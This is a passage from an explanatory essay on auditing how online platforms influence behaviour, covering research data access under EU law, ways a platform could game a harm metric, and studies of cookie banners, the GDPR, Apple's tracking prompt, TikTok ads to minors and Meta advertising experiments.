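Researchers can also ask real people to share what they see. Vecchione and colleagues describe how The Markup, an American news organisation, had a panel of volunteers install a custom browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Donated data can include what people did after seeing a post. But Anna's and Ruth's donated records would look the same, as their entries in the app's own log do.

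Users sometimes find problems that auditors didn't think to look for. Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues describe how users then noticed that the software focused on white faces and cropped out Black ones, and how they worked together to test it by posting pictures.

Platforms don't always tolerate outside research. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in meetings about data access, some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers.

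### Rearranging Google's results

A browser extension can also change the page before a volunteer sees it, so researchers can run an experiment without the platform's cooperation. *Out of Site* (2019) describes an early extension that silently removed Wikipedia links from Google's results, which often made the search engine perform much worse.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this method in *An engine not a camera* to measure how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. They had in mind the competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival price comparison sites down its results while displaying its own shopping service in prominent boxes. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

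From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used the researchers' Chrome extension while searching as usual. At each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, and randomly chose one of seven arrangements. One left the page unchanged. Three swapped two of the top three results, and three hid shopping boxes or ads, in one case while also swapping the top two results. Someone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the websites people visited. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, in case they behaved differently while still conscious of taking part.

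They collected 56,971 clicks and could use 45,625, almost all of them on Google. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place but 24 per cent when the extension moved it to second, a fall of 44 per cent. Moving it to third reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, ads, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. That estimate is less certain because such searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data.

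Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. A search engine that judged its rankings only by clicks could therefore have found support for several different orders. But Google's own first choice received more clicks at the top than other results did when placed there, which suggests its ranking also reflects what people find useful.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also work out what this could mean for a price comparison site. Suppose 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while it is among the top two results. If demotion and added boxes reduce clicks on a site in those positions by about 53 per cent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30 per cent, of the site's visitors.

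The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment measured where people clicked, not whether they wanted something different afterwards. It showed what Google could do by changing the order, but not why Google had chosen the order it used.

Researchers can't easily extend the method to TikTok, because most people use it in a phone app that browser extensions can't alter. They also can't make large changes without spoiling the service. A Bing experiment in the Commission's case against Google ended after one week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

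### Annual audits and descriptions of profiling

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, including the duty to assess systemic risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must let the auditor see all relevant data. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

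The first of these audits became public in late 2024. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

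But Scott and Jahangir also point out that the risk assessments and audits, which measure companies against the risks that the DSA lists, don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Much of what companies report is a count of their own activity. TikTok, for example, says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear how many it missed, and the count can't show whether a label changes what viewers believe. An auditor could confirm every number in such a report and still not know how the service affects people.

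Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act is narrower. It requires a gatekeeper to give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, update the description at least once a year and publish an overview. The first descriptions were due in March 2024. According to the Act's preamble, they should cover the data used, the purpose and duration of the profiling, and how the gatekeeper asks for consent.

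Under the preamble, a gatekeeper should also describe the impact of profiling, but only on its own services. A company could answer that profiling makes its ads more profitable without examining whether profiling makes anyone buy more. An investigator can still use these descriptions to learn which predictions exist and which data go into them.

### Researchers' access under Article 40

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data under Article 40 of the DSA. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For non-public data, a national regulator must first vet them. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán handles requests to many of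 the largest platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. X was fined in December 2025 partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. The regulator in the country where the platform is established normally has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a *reasoned request* for the data. If the regulator rejects the platform's objection to a request, the platform can ask for mediation, which may last another 40 working days. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, but they may justify stricter security. According to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), Irish law requires a platform to provide access once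 the regulator has issued a reasoned request.

In the preamble to these rules, the European Commission lists data that researchers can request, including the histories of what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. The test results are the most valuable of these for studying behaviour modification, because a platform's own experiments may already contain the comparison with a holdout group that outsiders can't make.

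However, researchers must specify the data they need and show that the request is necessary and proportionate, while only the platform knows what data it holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this the "data standoff". Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues needn't be complete. A researcher who has read about TikTok's control group could now try to request the experiment's results, provided they bear on risks in the EU, but she couldn't have named an experiment that no journalist had uncovered.

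Another obstacle, according to Pierri and colleagues, is that researchers often need data to win a grant and need a grant to pay for the long process of getting data. They also report that some platforms would prefer "independence by permission", in which researchers propose hypotheses and the platform tests them. The platform would then control the data and the test conditions, so readers would have to trust it on the points most in dispute.

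This route has been slow to produce results. Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026. In June, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* still predicted that the Irish regulator would soon issue a reasoned request. As of early December 2026, no published study of behaviour modification seems to have relied on such a request.

### Whether a law can require an experiment

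EU law can make a platform disclose experiments it has already run. The European Commission and national regulators can demand data to check a company's compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA), and can require it to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. But neither the DSA nor the Digital Markets Act expressly lets an outsider order a randomised experiment on users. If a platform never created a holdout group, it can truthfully tell a researcher that the results don't exist, which the Commission accepts as a possible justification for not providing data.

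The Commission might be able to have an experiment run indirectly. Article 35 of the DSA lists testing algorithms as one way a platform can reduce risks, and the Commission's 2023 audit rules let auditors use experiments. A platform under investigation could also offer to run one as a binding commitment, as TikTok did when it committed to withdraw its rewards for watching videos. There seems to be no public example of the Commission obtaining a holdout group in any of these ways.

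Britain's Online Safety Act goes somewhat further, because the regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to perform a test and let officials watch the results remotely. This power seems better suited to a demonstration than to comparing real users for months. Burnat and Davidson (2026) report in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that Ofcom has also proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. They warn that a platform could improve such a metric without making anyone safer.

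### How a platform can satisfy a metric without reducing harm

Suppose an auditor uses software to score every recommended post from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and passes a platform if the average is 0.20 or lower. The same harmful post may exist in several versions, with different captions, thumbnails or wording. If the software gives one version 0.95 and another 0.15, the platform can recommend the second. Its average falls, but users still see the same harmful message.

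Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor group versions that mean the same thing and give every version in a group the highest score that any of them received. Both versions of the harmful post then count as 0.95, so swapping one for the other achieves nothing. They call this a *semantic envelope*. It allows the auditor to calculate a limit on harm:

$$\text{share of harmful recommendations} \leq \frac{M}{\alpha} + \eta$$

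M is the average score after the repair. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and uses the lowest of these. The last term, η, is the largest error that could result from putting posts in the wrong group or mislabelling a group. If M is 0.20, α is 0.85 and η is 0, at most 23.5 per cent of recommendations can be harmful.

The test used invented catalogues of posts and a simulated platform that maximised its own benefit while staying within the limit of 0.20. In one catalogue, the platform passed the original audit even though all its recommendations were harmful. With the repair, the harmful share fell to 7.4 per cent. Across 500 random catalogues, the repair cut the average harmful share from 100 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Giving each group its average score instead of its highest also helped, but left 26.6 per cent of recommendations harmful.

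Real audits would be harder. People disagree about whether two posts mean the same thing, and a high average rate of agreement isn't enough, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few posts that reviewers had misjudged. If the scoring software misses every version of a harmful post, even the highest score in the group will be low. The repair also covers only what users see. Auditing what happens to users requires a different measure, which a platform may also be able to game. For instance, if an auditor counted only visits between 11 p.m. and midnight, the app could send its notifications at 12:05 a.m.

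### An audit that could answer the question

To find out whether the bedtime notifications change behaviour, an independent analyst would need the app's predictions before the test began. For each user, the company would give the analyst the probability that the user would return after bedtime, and list the notifications it had assumed the user would receive. The analyst would also publish in advance the baseline and what she would measure, including visits throughout the night.

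She would then choose the holdout group at random, so the company couldn't fill it with unusual users. The app would send that group no notifications after bedtime but otherwise treat it like everyone else. It would log every notification and every relevant change to its software for both groups. Such logs would have shown Meta's emergency measures during the 2020 election studies.

Suppose the app correctly predicted that 25 per cent of the users it could notify would return after their bedtimes, but only 20 per cent of the holdout group did. The forecast would be misleading if the company had sold it as a description of people's own habits, but not if the company had stated that it assumed notifications. With about 1,100 people in each group, the analyst would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of one percentage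 point, the analyst would need about 25,600 people in each group.

She could also test whether the app was pushing people to do what it predicted. She would raise the scores sent to the notification software for a random selection of users, while keeping their original predictions on file. If these users then returned more often than similar users with unaltered scores, the software was using its predictions in a way that helped make them come true.

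Under the DSA, platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The analyst would be more credible if the regulator appointed her, perhaps paying her from the supervisory fees that the largest platforms already pay the Commission. She would still depend on the company's engineers to carry out her instructions, so she would need to check their logs against data from a few test accounts and some volunteers' phones.

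Such an audit would intrude on people's privacy, because the analyst could see from the records when they go to bed and how often they fail to. She wouldn't need names, but months of late-night visits might be enough to identify someone. She could reduce the risk by working in a secure environment that the data never leave, and by publishing only averages. To measure sleep or mood as well, she would need volunteers to answer questions.

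The company would have to show an outside auditor its predictions and the timing of its experiments, which competitors would like to see. It could keep the model itself secret, since the auditor can compare the predictions with what happened afterwards without seeing the model. A confidentiality agreement and a delay before publication would remove most of the remaining risk of helping competitors, though a long delay would keep users waiting for the results.

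The harm to users is harder to reduce. If the notifications keep people awake, those outside the holdout group will go on losing sleep until the audit ends. If the regulator is testing a safeguard, the holdout group has to go without it, as TikTok's control group did. An ethics board could set a level of harm at which the test must stop. Where a safeguard probably protects children, the analyst could give every child one of two versions and compare them. She would learn which version worked better, but not whether either was better than having no safeguard.

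## What happened where consent, opt-outs and advertising limits were tried

No regulator seems to have run an audit like that yet. But EU legislators and Apple have limited tracking for hundreds of millions of people, and researchers have estimated the effects.

A limit can reduce the data companies collect, make their predictions less accurate, or weaken their influence on what people do. One of these can happen without the others, though people arguing about limits often treat them as the same. For instance, if the woman who looked at cordless drills refuses all tracking, the store loses data about her, but advertisers can still guess her interests from the pages she opens. If those guesses get worse, the store can show its ads to everyone in town, and she will see as many ads as before.

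### Cookie banners

In 2023 the analytics firm Advance Metrics recorded what visitors did with cookie banners. According to *Senseful Consense* (2026), 68 per cent ignored or closed the banner, 25.4 per cent accepted all cookies, 5.3 per cent rejected them all and 0.4 per cent opened the detailed settings. A website could therefore track about a quarter of these visitors if it treated silence as refusal, as EU law requires, but more than 90 per cent if it treated silence as agreement.

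Farronato and colleagues found a higher acceptance rate in their experiment with a browser extension, where people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative designs. Opponents of new limits can cite this as a sign that many people don't mind tracking, though habit may explain part of it. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that many participants in banner experiments click "accept" automatically because many real banners give them no proper choice. Participants may also expect the researchers to protect their data.

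In an earlier version of their study, Farronato and colleagues estimated that the best banner for consumers would make them 11 per cent better off than the most common design does, and would lower consent by 17 per cent. They also found that better-known companies get more people to consent, which gives large firms an advantage even without manipulative banners.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Farronato and colleagues estimate that a browser setting would benefit people 2.5 times as much as a ban on manipulative banners. This supports individual control, but not the way the EU has put it into practice, since the member states rejected a browser setting in October 2026. The estimates concern how well companies' data collection matches what people want, not whether people who refuse cookies are harder to influence.

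### Tracking after the GDPR

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted trackers on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers are software that collects data about visitors, for instance to choose ads or measure audiences. The average EU site had 16.6 trackers before the GDPR took effect and 22.8 afterwards. The average for sites outside the EU rose more, from 9.3 to 19.4. If EU sites had added as many, they would have averaged 26.7, so the researchers estimate that the GDPR prevented about four trackers per site, a reduction of 14.8 per cent.

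This calculation assumes that, without the GDPR, EU sites would have added as many trackers as the other sites, which started with far fewer and may have been catching up. Miller and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the law. But in a wider sample of 29,735 sites, they estimated a reduction of only about one tracker per site. In the main sample, more than half of the reduction came from trackers that collect and share personal data, while the GDPR had little effect on advertising trackers.

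The number of trackers on a site is also only a rough measure of how much data it shares. A site that drops three obscure trackers and keeps Google's may still send Google everything it sent before. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found signs of this when they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites in 2018 while appearing to be a French user. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent as a result, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

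Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. Sites' use of advertising suppliers fell by 24 per cent at first. In December it was still 6 per cent lower, and concentration in that market was still 6.3 per cent higher. These results give some support to opponents of limits, who claim that privacy rules favour large firms, but the lasting effect was modest and the researchers didn't measure prices. Concentration rose whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites' choice of suppliers caused the rise, rather than users' choices.

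The rebound may have as much to do with enforcement as with the law itself. According to Johnson and colleagues, three-quarters of the initial drop came within two days of the deadline, but regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Other researchers found that websites loaded cookies before visitors had answered the consent banner. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, so Johnson and colleagues can't say how much of the rebound was ordinary growth.

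Few researchers have measured whether the GDPR made predictions worse. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Aridor, Che and Salz used records from a company that predicts purchases for online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers, but it could follow the rest for longer, and its predictions about them didn't get significantly worse. The researchers think the remaining data were cleaner because people who care about privacy could now refuse tracking altogether. Previously, these people had deleted their cookies, which made one person look like several.

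### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT). An iPhone app must now ask permission before using the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Early reports put the share of people who agreed at 11 to 15 per cent, according to PPC Land. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) cites 17 per cent for March 2022. The measurement company Adjust put the average at 38 per cent in early 2026, though it may count differently.

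Fewer people agreed to Apple's prompt than to the cookie banners in the browser experiment. The GDPR also requires consent before tracking, so treating silence as refusal can't by itself explain the difference. The people and services differ, and so does who designs the request. The company that wants the data usually designs a website's banner, while Apple designs most of its prompt and withholds the identifier if the user says no.

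Online shops that advertised on Meta's services lost sales. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) used data from more than 4,200 shops. Click rates fell by 37 per cent on the Meta ads that ATT affected most, those that Meta's software aimed at likely buyers. Many shops moved spending to Google, but the study's final version estimates that shops that had relied heavily on Meta still lost 8 to 40 per cent of their revenue compared with less dependent shops, depending on the method. Smaller shops bore most of the loss.

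Opponents of limits can fairly cite this as evidence that targeting helps small businesses. It is weaker evidence that people bought less overall, because a customer who never saw a small shop's ad may have bought the same thing from a larger shop.

App makers coped better with Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) than the advertising industry had predicted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over 18 months. Fewer new apps appeared on the App Store at first, but the number of apps soon recovered, and the researchers found no meaningful change in apps' ratings or the number of reviews they received. Few free apps started charging. According to PPC Land, the economist Reinhold Kesler found that ATT raised the chance that an app had an upfront price by 0.071 percentage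 points, or about 7 apps in 10,000.

### Fraud after Apple's change

Bian and colleagues tested whether ATT benefited consumers by comparing American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users, since ATT affected iPhones but not Android phones. After ATT, complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator fell by 6.1 per cent in zip codes where the share was 10 percentage points higher, relative to other areas. They estimate that ATT prevented about $274 million in fraud losses a year, roughly 2 per cent of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing in 2024.

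Areas with many iPhones tend to be richer, so something else that reduced fraud in richer areas after April 2021 could distort the result. But before ATT, complaints had followed similar trends in areas with more and fewer iPhones. The fall was also concentrated in frauds that depend on personal data, such as account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. On illegal online markets, prices for financial data and data from phones rose, as one would expect if supply had shrunk. The researchers also found that after Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers in 2017, before the rules took effect, fraud complaints rose in areas where the providers had poor data practices.

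This is unusually direct evidence that limiting data collection can protect people, and it supports data rights and strict limits on collection, such as Maryland's. It doesn't show that ATT reduced platforms' influence, because the harm came from criminals who obtained the data, not from platforms changing their users' behaviour.

### The competition cases against Apple

Apple shows a separate prompt instead of the ATT prompt for its own personalised ads, which use data from its own services. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, thought the separate prompt steered people towards agreeing, while the ATT prompt steered them towards refusing other companies' tracking, partly through a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking". The authority closed the case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement, PPC Land reports. Apple denied breaking the law but agreed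 to make the prompts more alike, remove the symbol and the word, and give app makers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data.

The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 because its tracking rules were unnecessarily complex and disadvantaged smaller publishers. Italy fined it €98.6 million that December because app makers had to ask users for consent twice. All three authorities objected to how Apple designed the limit, and the Bundeskartellamt expressly accepted that Apple may protect privacy more than the law requires. A company that limits tracking on its own platform can use the rules to favour its own advertising, so regulators have some reason not to leave such limits to companies.

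Apple has four months to make the German changes, which apply only in Germany. If many more people there then accept tracking while rates in neighbouring countries stay the same, much of the earlier refusal was probably due to the design of the prompt.

### Who uses the off switches

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and auditors have checked that they do. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram, in which EY inspected each service and confirmed that users could easily find and change the setting. Its reports on the two services were almost identical. This kind of check can't show how many people use the setting or what happens to them when they do.

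The best evidence on what happens when people change feeds comes from experiments in which researchers assigned the feed. In the 2020 election study, people given a chronological feed used the apps much less, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. People who choose to switch may react differently. For instance, they may already be trying to use the apps less, so a platform couldn't learn much about the feed's effect by comparing them with everyone else.

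A platform could get a better answer by showing a prominent offer of the other feed to a random group of users. Suppose 2 per cent of users normally switch and the offer raises this to 12 per cent. If average viewing in the group falls by one minute a day, and the offer affects only people who switch because of it, those people each watch 10 minutes less a day. If the offer persuades almost nobody, regulators would learn that people don't want the other feed enough to switch.

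### TikTok's ads for teenagers

The EU has banned profiled advertising to minors outright, so the ban's effect doesn't depend on anyone finding a setting. To test whether it works, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany. In each pair, one account had a birth date that made its owner 16 or 17, and the other's owner was 20 or 21. The accounts otherwise had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. (The researchers dropped a pair interested in politics because their software classified its videos poorly.)

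They first signalled each account's interest to TikTok by searching for videos on the topic, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. In December 2025, they then ran every account for an hour a day for ten days, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos. A model that analyses images and text classified 1,346 of them as some form of advertising. Two researchers separately checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model's category in about nine cases out of ten.

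TikTok seemed to obey the ban for *formal ads*, which advertisers pay TikTok to show. It showed 515 of them to the three adult accounts and only 28 to the three teenage accounts. The adult fitness account received 301, while the 17-year-old's fitness account received none. Only 4 of the 28 ads shown to the teenage accounts matched their assigned interests. Three of those went to the gaming account, but it received only seven formal ads in total, too few to suggest that TikTok was targeting it.

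The results were very different for promotions that TikTok isn't paid to show, such as a video in which a cosmetics brand pays a creator to praise its lipstick. The teenage accounts saw 237 of these, of which 217 (92 per cent) matched the account's interest and 223 weren't labelled as promotional.

| Teenage account | Promotions matching its interest | Promotions on the same topic shown to the other teenage accounts |
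|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) |

These promotions are legal under the ban because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid specifically to promote. TikTok can't use a 16-year-old's profile to choose the lipstick video for her if the brand pays TikTok to show it, but it can if the brand pays the creator instead. EU consumer law forbids hidden advertising, but doesn't specifically require platforms to stop recommending it to minors based on their profiles.

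The study doesn't show whether TikTok favours promotions that match a teenager's interests or just recommends beauty videos, some of which are promotions. If 90 per cent of what the beauty account saw was about beauty, a 92 per cent match among promotions wouldn't be surprising. Either way, TikTok uses a girl's past behaviour to choose the promotions she sees. If ordinary recommendation explains the result, a rule against targeting ads wouldn't be enough. TikTok would have to identify promotions and keep them out of minors' personalised feeds.

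Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and ban profiling minors for any of it. They would also make platforms find and label promotions that creators haven't disclosed, which would inevitably lead to mistakes. If 20 videos in a TikTok feed of 100 were promotions, and software correctly classified 90 per cent of both the promotions and the ordinary videos, TikTok would find 18 promotions but also restrict 8 ordinary videos. That may be acceptable to protect children, though teenagers who make unpaid make-up reviews might object to having their videos restricted.

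The audit was small and used new accounts that each had a single interest. It also can't show whether the ban reduced TikTok's influence, because automated accounts have no desires for ads to change. The adult accounts show what a 16-year-old might see if she gave a false birth date.

### Advertising without personal data

The best evidence on whether data make ads more influential comes from a randomised experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025). One of the researchers works at Meta. The team studied *offsite data*, which are records of what people do on other companies' websites and apps. They estimated what an advertiser pays for each extra customer, meaning someone who wouldn't have bought without the ad.

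With offsite data, the median cost of gaining an extra customer was $38.16. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that this would rise by 31 per cent, to $49.93, if losing the data made ads less effective by the median amount. For $1,000, an advertiser would then get about 20 extra customers instead of 26. If the data had only helped Meta find people who were going to buy anyway, losing it wouldn't have changed the number of extra customers. Supporters of a ban on targeting can cite this as evidence that tracking makes ads change more people's behaviour, although the ads would keep about three-quarters of their effect without the offsite data.

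Opponents of limits can cite the same experiment. Limits would hurt small advertisers disproportionately, and ads that used offsite data brought in more long-term customers per dollar. Those customers probably weren't tricked into their first purchase, since they came back.

Websites that sell advertising space could lose even more than advertisers. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which ad prices fell by half without cookies. If that is typical, these websites would earn more from contextual ads than from targeted ads only if a tax on targeted ads, like the one Paul Romer proposed, exceeded 50 per cent.

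There is less evidence on what users gain or lose. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Todri, who found that people with ad blockers search less for products, spend less online and buy less from brands that are new to them. This suggests that ads inform people as well as persuade them. But ad blockers remove ads entirely, so the study can't show the effect of ads chosen without people's data.

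In the largest experiment on users' satisfaction, Facebook has for years shown no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5 per cent of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. Ads don't seem to make users value Facebook much less, which weakens the claim that advertising makes the service worse for them. But this experiment can also miss harm from ads, because someone who overspends because of an ad may never blame Facebook for it.

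### Evidence that is still missing

Researchers have measured data collection most often, because outsiders can count trackers. Companies rarely publish how accurate their predictions are, so there is little evidence on whether limits make those predictions less accurate. The Meta experiment measured influence on purchases, but none of these studies of tracking limits measured whether people scroll less, sleep more or become harder to persuade of things unrelated to shopping when companies hold less data about them.

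A regulator could find out how much a particular kind of data improves a platform's predictions by requiring the platform to report its accuracy for the same users with and without that data. Suppose that, given a buyer and a non-buyer, its model can identify the buyer 80 per cent of the time with location data and 79 per cent without. The platform could then hardly argue that it needs people's locations to show relevant ads. If accuracy fell to 60 per cent without the data, its argument would be much stronger, though people could still object to being tracked.

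To measure influence, researchers would have to randomise users instead of advertisers. One group would see ads chosen using their profiles, and the other would see the same number of ads chosen only by context. With the users' permission, researchers would track their spending at every shop for about a year. If both groups spent the same in total but at different shops, personal data would mainly affect who makes the sale. If the group that saw ads chosen only by context spent less, using personal data would have led people to buy more.

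The researchers would also need to ask people some months later whether they were glad of what they had bought. If the group without profiling regretted fewer purchases, that would support restricting profiling. Opponents of a ban would have the better case if that group had instead missed out on things they would have been pleased to find, such as the left-handed carpenter's chisels.
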